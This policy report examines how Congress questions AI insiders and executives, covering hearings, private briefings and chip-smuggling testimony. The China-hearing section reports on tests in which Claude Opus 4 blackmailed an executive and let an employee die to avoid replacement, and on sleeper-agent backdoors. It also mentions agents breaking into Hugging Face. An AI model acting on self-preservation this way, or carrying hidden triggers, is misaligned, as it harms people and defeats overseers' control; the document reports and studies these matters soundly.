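On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that neither company was acting responsibly.

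Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also stresses that he did not call either company's safety work fake. Coxon's accusation was that racing towards superintelligence was itself irresponsible, and he did not allege any particular misconduct.

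Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how humans can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members of Congress to take note of them. The replies were good evidence that people at Anthropic were afraid, as Toner had told the Senate two years earlier, but much weaker evidence that the fear was justified.

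The post had over 115 million views by the next day and over 150 million by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). No hearing on AI had come close to such an audience, though not every view meant that someone read the post. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the message itself was familiar. The timing probably helped, since AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer and OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warning a few days before.

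### Congress's reaction

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from insiders and included lawmakers who seldom spoke about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. Lieu promoted an existing bill that would require developers to build an off switch into AI systems.

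Some of this activity began before Coxon's post. Cruz said he was working with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for some time. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a week after the post, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

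Congressional leaders were in less of a hurry. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them on a data center bill. Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The main result that month was a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models, which AI executives signed with President Trump on September 29.

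Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The ranking member of one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The lawmaker favoured a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI in depth.

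### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified to the New York City Council five days after Hawley's September 30 hearing on rogue AI agents, where he was not a witness. The council was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, in its first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council used subpoenas, which it rarely does, to bring in Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

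Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to automate his own job. He also said that AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. A regulator could test that last claim by asking for the companies' code review records.

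Kokotajlo argued that developers were bad at noticing when their safety methods had failed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had earned reasonable scores on tests of their alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions), and OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, but his most useful evidence was his account of Google's decision to sign a contract with the Pentagon, which emails and dates could confirm or refute. He had opposed the contract and sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating the proposal. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk from AI was.

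### Testimony or a public post

Coxon's post reached far more people than any testimony, and he did not need a committee chair to invite him. But nobody could make him answer a follow-up question, whereas a witness before Congress faces questions from members and possible prosecution for a deliberate lie. In practice this scrutiny can be slight, since no senator followed up on Saunders's claim about security, while Coxon's colleagues publicly backed him within hours. Even so, Coxon's testimony in New York was easier to check than his post because it described how people worked.

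The legal risks help explain why public warnings are often vague. A former employee who publishes test results or describes a security flaw may face a ruinous lawsuit, while one who predicts human extinction reveals no trade secret and, without a nondisparagement agreement, gives the company little to sue over. Hubinger and Marks also took a risk, because whistleblower laws would have given them little protection if Anthropic had punished them for their posts. Grassley's bill would make it safer to take specific evidence to Congress, and such evidence might persuade the anonymous ranking member.

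The effects are harder to compare. Within days, Coxon's post changed what members of Congress talked about, though the summer's security incidents had already made them more receptive. The post produced no binding law that month. The 2024 hearing drew much less attention, but three of the senators who took part later sponsored a bill that contained one of the witnesses' main requests. An insider can also use both routes. Coxon's post made him well known, and a month later he gave New York's lawmakers details that it had left out.

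## Getting AI executives to answer

Former insiders can describe what they saw at a company, but only its leaders can hand over its records or promise to change its conduct. A committee chair has five main ways to get answers from them: invite an executive to testify, accept a more junior witness, meet the company in private, issue a subpoena, or ask the full chamber to hold someone who defies a subpoena in contempt of Congress.

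### From invitation to contempt

An invitation can produce public testimony within weeks and avoids a legal fight. But it gives the executive some control, because lawyers can negotiate the date and topics, and a chief executive is more likely to accept if the hearing seems likely to be friendly. The executive can also refuse, as Altman did in September 2026, with no consequence except bad publicity.

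A company may offer a substitute for its chief executive. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it sent Logan Graham, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to a House hearing. Such a witness often understands the models better than the chief executive. But the head of a testing team can't commit the company to delaying a product, and can truthfully say that other people made the decision a member is asking about.

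In a private briefing, companies will show a committee things they would not show in a televised hearing, including a dangerous model at work. Members then find it hard to use that information publicly, and outsiders can't check it.

A subpoena requires an executive to appear. Many House chairs can issue one alone, while Senate chairs often need the ranking member's consent or a committee vote. The threat of a subpoena may be enough. CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026) reports that Huang agreed to a closed House interview after Republicans threatened to subpoena him. A subpoena also makes the witness adversarial, so they will probably volunteer nothing. The Fifth Amendment lets people, but not companies, refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, so a demand for a company's test logs can be harder to resist than a demand for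 its chief executive's testimony.

Holding a witness in contempt normally requires a vote of the full House or Senate. In a criminal case, the chamber refers the witness to the Justice Department, and a conviction carries one to twelve months in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. But the department can decline to prosecute, so the threat is weak against a witness whom the president wants to protect. Criminal contempt can also be a slow way to get answers from other witnesses. In September 2024 the Senate unanimously referred Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, for ignoring a subpoena. It was the Senate's first criminal contempt referral in more than 50 years, and the committee had no testimony from him when that Congress ended.

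The Senate can instead ask a federal judge to order a witness to comply. It did this in 2016 against the head of Backpage, an advertising website that a subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. The judge issued the order that August, ten months after the subcommittee had demanded documents, and an AI company can release several models in that time. The House can go to court too, but its subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, so a witness who stalls until January may escape unless the new House issues another.

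### Four executives before the Senate Commerce Committee

Four executives accepted Cruz's invitation to appear before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025: Altman, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud computing company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 of the committee's 28 members as present. Only seven senators had taken part in the hearing with former insiders eight months earlier.

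The executives mostly explained what they needed from the government: electricity, faster permits, skilled immigrants, and export rules that let them sell abroad. Some of this was useful to the committee for writing laws. Smith said that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for its building projects in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months.

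AI safety got much less attention. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, found almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of risks to human survival. The choice of witnesses made this more likely, because every company on the panel sold to, bought from or invested in at least one of the others, which gave the witnesses little reason to contradict each other.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic, was on the panel at Altman's first Senate hearing in May 2023. When Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal asked Altman again, and Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

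The 2025 hearing passed few of the five tests. Cruz announced in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, that he would soon release a bill to remove barriers to AI, so the testimony can't have inspired it. Altman promised that OpenAI would release a leading open model that summer, and it did so in August, but he had already announced the plan in March. Nine senators sent him written questions, and the committee printed his answers.

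Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member, asked Intrator how the United States could be sure that chips sold to a country such as Malaysia would not end up in China, a question close to the subject that would bring Huang to Congress. He replied that if American companies did not supply the world, someone else would. That may be true, but it does not explain how a seller would know where its chips had gone.

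### Altman on licensing in 2023 and 2025

Cruz asked all four witnesses how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous", Su agreed, and Smith warned against requiring advance approval. Intrator said only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Cruz later claimed that all four had agreed it would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. This overstated Intrator's answer.

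Two years earlier, under oath, Altman had recommended something close to prior approval. He told Senator Kennedy he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and set tests that a model must pass before release. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to revoke a licence and put a company out of business, and Altman said it clearly should.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
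|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A licence for systems above a threshold of capability | Prior approval on the European model would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | A model must pass specific tests before release | Government standards could be helpful but were not needed; industry should work them out first |
| Self-regulation | Government intervention "will be critical" | Not sufficient, but policy could easily go too far |
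| Arrival of AGI | "This may take a long time" | OpenAI was confident of reaching it before President Trump left office |

Altman's position had changed, but less than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz had asked a leading question about a broad system, while Altman's 2023 proposal covered only the most powerful models. Brian Schatz pointed out in 2025 that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval. When he asked whether companies could simply regulate themselves, Altman said no. Altman also told Klobuchar that he favoured risk-based rules. He could consistently have supported licences for a few models while opposing a licence requirement for every model, but he did not draw that distinction in his answer to Cruz.

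One explanation is that Altman had learned from experience. He told Schatz that he had become more afraid of excessive regulation as he learned how the world works. He had some evidence for this, since Europe's approval process delayed OpenAI's new products there, and he thought American models were ahead of China's, but not by "a huge amount of time". By then more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI had far more experience of how people used its models.

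The other explanation is political. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the session as a notable shift in posture for industry leaders such as Altman. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, observed that senators had discussed how to rein in AI when Joe Biden was president, and how to build more of it after Trump returned. thezvi's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman may also have been serving his business in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead and a licence requirement might have burdened smaller rivals more.

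The political explanation fits the testimony better. In 2023 Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the case for licensing rested on the approach of AGI, which would be powerful enough to need serious treatment, and not on what models could do at the time. By 2025 he expected AGI within four years, so by his own argument licensing had become more urgent. The lessons he said he had learned all concerned the drawbacks of regulation and did not address the danger he had originally given as the reason for it.

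Altman's emphasis changed again in 2026. Hashim and colleagues note that by early December, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people in control of AI. Hashim and colleagues also describe a new Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which they say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both the evidence and the politics had changed by then, so Altman's latest position doesn't show which of them influences him.

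### Private briefings on Mythos

The House Homeland Security Committee relied heavily on private meetings in the spring of 2026. Its chair, Garbarino, was already holding closed roundtables with AI executives when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed his staff in separate classified sessions in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Each company had a new model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages.

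On May 13, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to committee members. Logan Graham led the briefing with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy at the company. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a committee aide as saying that members watched the model identify and reason through software vulnerabilities. Members also asked which federal agencies were using it. The National Security Agency reportedly had access, but CISA, which protects civilian government networks, did not.

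Garbarino said that such meetings helped the committee identify risks and make sure Congress was "asking the right questions", but this doesn't explain why they had to be private. The April sessions were classified, which was reason enough to close them. The May briefing seems not to have been classified, since Democrats on the committee were asking for a separate classified one. There was still a good case for closing it, because publicly demonstrating how to find flaws in widely used software could help criminals exploit those flaws before anyone had fixed them.

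Private demonstrations can also change minds. At another briefing in April, members saw how people could use jailbroken models to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said the models needed guardrails. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind". Witnesses had described jailbreaks to Congress since at least 2024, but trying one evidently made more of an impression.

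The objection to these meetings is that the public gets no record. Nearly everything known about the Mythos demonstration comes from an anonymous aide and a second unnamed person. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, the second person said members had discussed safeguards for advanced models but gave no details. If Anthropic made a promise about those safeguards, nobody outside the room can check whether the company kept it. A false statement at such a briefing might be a crime, but without a transcript it would be hard to prove what anyone said.

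Members who miss a briefing are also at a disadvantage, because they can't read a transcript as they could after a hearing. Ogles missed the May briefing, as did Bennie Thompson, the committee's ranking member, and Delia Ramirez, the ranking member of Ogles's subcommittee. Ramirez had to rely on a summary from staff.

Ogles planned a public hearing on Mythos, and his subcommittee held one on AI security three weeks later. None of the four witnesses came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The private briefings may well have helped members ask better questions at the hearing, but the two companies did not have to answer again on the record.

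### Questioning Jensen Huang

Two House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in private, but on the record, on December 1, 2026. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and American export rules bar it from selling the best ones to China. The committees wanted to know whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had passed Nvidia's chips to Chinese buyers.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang gave a transcribed interview, which takes place behind closed doors but produces a record that the committee can publish. It lasted nearly 12 hours, so questioners had time for long follow-ups that five-minute rounds prevent. Members still came out frustrated, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (Associated Press, 2026). But *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House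 Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling. The next day the committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whose account contradicted Huang's (PBS News, *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry*, 2026). Separate interviews make such contradictions easier to find, because neither witness hears the other's answers.

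Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, this time under oath. He told its chair, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said he did not believe Megaspeed had done so, but that Nvidia was still investigating. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang replied that those users were not his customers, and that knowing who they were was "a real problem for the world". He said Nvidia had developed software to help locate its chips, but that some buyers and countries might not accept it. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, give the fullest account of these exchanges.

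Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked what Huang had told Nvidia's board about his relationships. Huang said that he had not volunteered the information and that the board had not asked until recently. Ricketts said he didn't believe a word of it and proposed subpoenaing the directors. *Jensen Huang testimony* (Bomey and Curi, 2026) reports that Scott and the ranking member, Elizabeth Warren, both said they would consider it. Subpoenaing the directors would be more useful than recalling Huang to repeat his account, because they could confirm or contradict it from their own knowledge.

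The committee had also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Huang was scheduled for a further session before the House Intelligence Committee on December 9 (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Summoned For December 9 US House Intelligence Hearing* (2026)).

If Nvidia's directors defied a subpoena, a criminal referral might achieve little before 2029. While Huang was still testifying, President Trump defended him online and said that the investigation should be "concise". A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. However, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* that the department itself had issued new subpoenas. The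 Senate would probably do better to sue, but that would require support from the full Senate, which Democrats will control from January.

### Why smuggling drew a harder response than safety

The most obvious difference is that smuggling chips is illegal. Congress and the Commerce Department had already decided which chips could not go to China, so the committee could ask who had broken the rules and demand the evidence. No federal law sets a safety standard for frontier models, so a senator who thinks a company tested a model too little has to first argue about how much testing would have been enough, and an executive can always reply that experts disagree.

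Smuggling also helps a rival that both parties fear. At the May 2025 hearing, competition with China was the main argument for leaving AI companies alone. The same argument counted against an American company accused of letting its chips reach China. Scott, from the president's party, told Huang that he did not care how rich or indispensable Huang was. A Republican chair would find it harder to say that to an executive accused of moving too fast.

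Hashim and colleagues stress Huang's answers. In their account, his claim that he had been unaware of any diversion only made members angrier, and Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". Warren asked whether he had counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told a reporter. Questions like hers have definite answers, so an evasion is easy to notice, whereas nobody could check Altman's prediction about licensing in that way.

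None of this explains the timing. Warren told Huang that smuggled Nvidia chips had already been front-page news, and Cantwell had raised the risk of diversion in May 2025. Congress turned on Huang only after the affair became public. The affair led to his removal for about 11 days, until the board reinstated him. The export rules and the rivalry with China gave committees grounds for subpoenas, but they probably became willing to issue them because of the scandal. This is only partly encouraging for safety, because committees may not act until there is a story about a person, even when they have a clear law and a common enemy.

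In the same week as the Huang hearings, members of Congress also put forward two frontier AI safety bills, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest so far. Writing a bill is a reasonable response to a problem that no law covers, but it doesn't make anyone hand over documents in the meantime.

### What the tobacco executives' answers achieved

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before Henry Waxman's House subcommittee on health. Ron Wyden, then a congressman from Oregon, asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. All seven denied it, most by saying they believed it was not. The hearing produced no quick result. Republicans won the House that November, so Waxman lost the chairmanship, and none of the seven was ever charged with perjury.

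The denials became more damaging when internal company documents emerged. Within weeks, newspapers reported that the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. Dozens of states sued the industry, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. A federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The documents were mostly responsible for these results, but the sworn testimony made it easy to see the contrast between what the companies said and what they knew.

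Huang chose his words similarly. He said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. That statement could be true even if thousands of chips reached China. Letters from the Commerce Department, which would show what officials had told Nvidia about Megaspeed, may be the equivalent of the Brown & Williamson papers. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded them.

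Altman's warning about prior approval was an opinion, so no document could disprove it. To get testimony of lasting value from an AI executive, a committee would have to ask about the company's own records, such as which safety tests a model failed before release and who approved the release despite the failures.

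## How a hearing about China came to discuss loss of control

A hearing's stated topic partly determines whether an AI executive faces a hard question about safety. The chair usually announces the title and witnesses about a week ahead. Witnesses write their statements to fit the title, and staff draft questions from those statements, so a subject the chair left out can easily go undiscussed. The ranking member can still raise it in an opening statement, and other members can raise it during their five minutes of questioning.

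On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on China held a hearing on how America could stay ahead in AI. Fourteen members asked questions. Four of them, two from each party, asked about AI systems that turn against people or escape human control.

### How the chair framed the hearing

*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), a notice from the House Select Committee on China, announced a hearing on how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI. Moolenaar titled the hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Accepting that wording meant agreeing that America should lead, which left only the reasons and methods open.

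The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI center; and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Moolenaar opened by placing AI at the center of a new Cold War, according to the House Select Committee on China's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He also promoted the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips.

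The framing clearly influenced Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican. Congress was then debating whether to block state AI laws for a decade. LaHood read out the hearing's title and asked whether leaving the states free to regulate would stop America from winning. His question treated rules mainly as an obstacle, but Beall and Clark both argued for federal rules in reply. Beall said that an accident had led to such heavy regulation that America lost much of the benefit of nuclear power, and that sensible guardrails now could prevent the same overreaction to AI.

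### Krishnamoorthi's film clip

The ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, did the most to widen the subject. In his opening statement, he played a clip he said was from *The Matrix* and described it as the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army". He called that army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention.

A film is not evidence about real AI systems, and Krishnamoorthi immediately went on to warn that China wanted to dominate AGI. But he concluded that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but pointed out that no one knows how to ensure that AGI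 would do either. If so, the bill would keep AGI off the market unless it let regulators accept weak evidence of compliance.

Anthropic had just published a test in which an AI called Alex could let an employee called Kyle die after learning that he wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi also asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark explained that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations to study what they do. Krishnamoorthi said that the answer was therefore yes, and Clark replied, "Correct."

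### Dunn and the blackmail test

Clark had described another of Anthropic's tests in his opening statement. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional firm. They gave it emails suggesting that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the firm kept using it. Models from the other major companies behaved similarly. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

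Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work with the government on it. He then said that outsiders would not hear about such behaviour in Chinese models, and that "severe risks could come from" them.

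Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to seem harmless until a trigger phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a model for such a "sleeper agent".

Dunn had reason to doubt the reassurance. Publishing a test shows that a company looked for a problem, not that it can fix it. Companies also published these results voluntarily. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark made the same contrast, saying of such accidents that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Yet the behaviour he described came from Anthropic's model and those of its competitors. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, the company took days to find out.

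### Moran on automated AI research

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, began by accurately explaining that modern AI differs from older software because programmers do not write each rule, and the system in effect writes its own. He expected AI systems to do their own research and development soon, sometimes in ways that people can't control. He asked how America could benefit from automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same.

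Clark wanted American intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could already do such research. He also said that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. This was his most direct statement of the danger. When one model designs the next, a flaw could pass between them with less human checking.

Moran then asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system can build its own successors, and said the government had to be involved in testing by then. Moran had asked about China, but Beall's answer applied to the technology, whoever owned it.

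Clark's written testimony included relevant figures that no member brought up. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. An updated model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. On this one measure, American systems were much closer than DeepSeek's to Beall's red line.

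### Tokuda's unanswered question

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, spent most of her time on budget cuts at federal agencies and a possible tax on AI revenue. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems and harm the world. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that every government would have to deal with. This question directly challenged the idea that American leadership would be enough. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

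In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) gave written answers on September 10 to two other members, but not to Tokuda. The written follow-up should have made up for the five-minute limit, but it produced nothing from him on the question.

### Why members left the script

Most of the 100 minutes still went to chips, energy, jobs and Chinese espionage, but the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said members showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The September 2024 hearing with former insiders had covered AGI in more depth, but that was much of its purpose, whereas in June 2025 members of both parties raised the subject at a hearing about China.

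Two of the witnesses, Clark and Beall, helped by warning about loss of control in their opening statements, so members could ask about it without changing the subject. On the morning of the hearing, Clark had told Semafor that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do besides winning (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025). Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark, and Dunn greeted him as someone he already knew.

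The hearing's focus on China still influenced the answers. When Krishnamoorthi asked whether Claude could guess what someone had left out of a diary, Clark said that it sometimes could, and that this was why American intelligence services needed the technology. He thus answered a question about privacy or manipulation with a reason to adopt AI faster.

### Speed against control

The argument for speed rests on the premise that the country with the best AI will gain a large and lasting advantage. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, described China as a "fast follower" that absorbs other countries' inventions and improves on them. He thought America could fail by slowing down out of fear, or by carelessly letting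 China take its ideas and data. He also said he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks, but gave no evidence.

Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, had put the case more bluntly in February. When Axios (2025) asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer addressed only which government should control AGI, although the question was about a system that no government controls.

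Beall argued that America was in two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. If a superintelligent system escaped its developers, he argued, people in both countries would suffer, largely regardless of who built it. In his prepared statement, Beall (2025) wrote that this race "cannot be won – only survived" and that America might need a treaty. He said neither of these things to the committee, proposing only that America consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He may have softened his message for members who had come to talk about beating China.

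Someone who accepts both arguments must still judge how likely a loss of control is, and whether American caution would make it less likely. If China would build the same system a few months later with fewer safeguards, an American slowdown would achieve little. But if China mostly follows America, it will also speed up when America does, as thezvi pointed out. Mahnken's description of China can therefore support arguments for or against slowing down.

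Beall reconciled the arguments by measuring the gap between the countries rather than America's own speed. America could be careful at home and keep its lead if it also slowed China down, for example by restricting chip exports. This seems feasible based on Clark's figures. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek was about six months behind the best American models, so an American company could spend a month checking a model for hidden behaviour and still be ahead. But export controls do not reduce the competition among American companies, which the former insiders had blamed for rushed testing.

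Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that speed and safety seemed to conflict. Clark denied that they had so far, and said that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell more cars and that safer AI would similarly attract customers. Later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, even if these only verified a company's own standards. Clark said this showed how hard it was to weigh safety against "moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early to decide.

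Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Customers will pay for a reliable product but have less reason to pay for a delay that protects other people. Clark wanted national security tests agreed within a year because he expected "powerful AI", which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", by late 2026 or early 2027. On that timetable, Congress would have had only a few months to make the tests compulsory.

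| Witness | Recommendations on China | Recommendations on control |
|---|---|---|
| Mahnken | Combine export controls with other defences against the theft of data and inventions | Rely on democratic values; lead allies towards a shared approach |
| Beall | Track chips; stop Chinese firms from renting them through the cloud; decide when a model is too dangerous to publish openly | Classified tests for loss of control and use as a weapon; federal guardrails; possible talks with China |
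| Clark | Tighten chip controls; add 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 | Federal transparency rules; more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, and a permanent legal basis for it |

### Two hearings about benefits

On March 3, 2026, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Given that title, a witness who wanted to warn about superintelligence would first have had to show that the warning wasn't hype. "Safety" mostly meant the safety of patients and workers, and three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell medical AI, robots and industrial software.

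China is again the main risk in Legis1's account, *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Budd warned that China was well placed to spread AI quickly, and Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics said that Chinese humanoid robots had security flaws and sent data to remote servers. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, was less optimistic than the others, but his complaint was that America had missed a goal of doubling its AI research spending. Legis1 names job losses and biased algorithms as Democrats' concerns, but it quotes no member who asked about them or about loss of control.

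The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on June 11, 2026, was titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", according to the AI Now Institute, whose co-director Sarah Myers West testified. Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member, criticized the industry on affordability. She said that household electricity prices had risen more than 16% since President Trump took office and could rise another 40% by 2030, partly because of data centers. She also warned about job losses and about companies borrowing more than a trillion dollars for AI, which could cause a financial crisis if they failed to repay it.

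Warren then asked each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies. Two, including Myers West, said no, and the other two avoided a direct answer. On China, Warren named three chip bills and asked the chair, Tim Scott, to schedule a markup that month. Scott responded by asking whether she was giving up the rest of her time. This account comes from the Democrats' release, which may omit other risks that Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee raised. Warren did not mention loss of control at the hearing, which took place about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

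All three hearings had titles about American success in AI, and they differed most in their witnesses. Only the June 2025 panel included witnesses who raised loss of control in their opening statements. Three hearings are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a member who wants to broaden a hearing should try to influence the witness list before worrying about the title.

### What the June 2025 hearing produced

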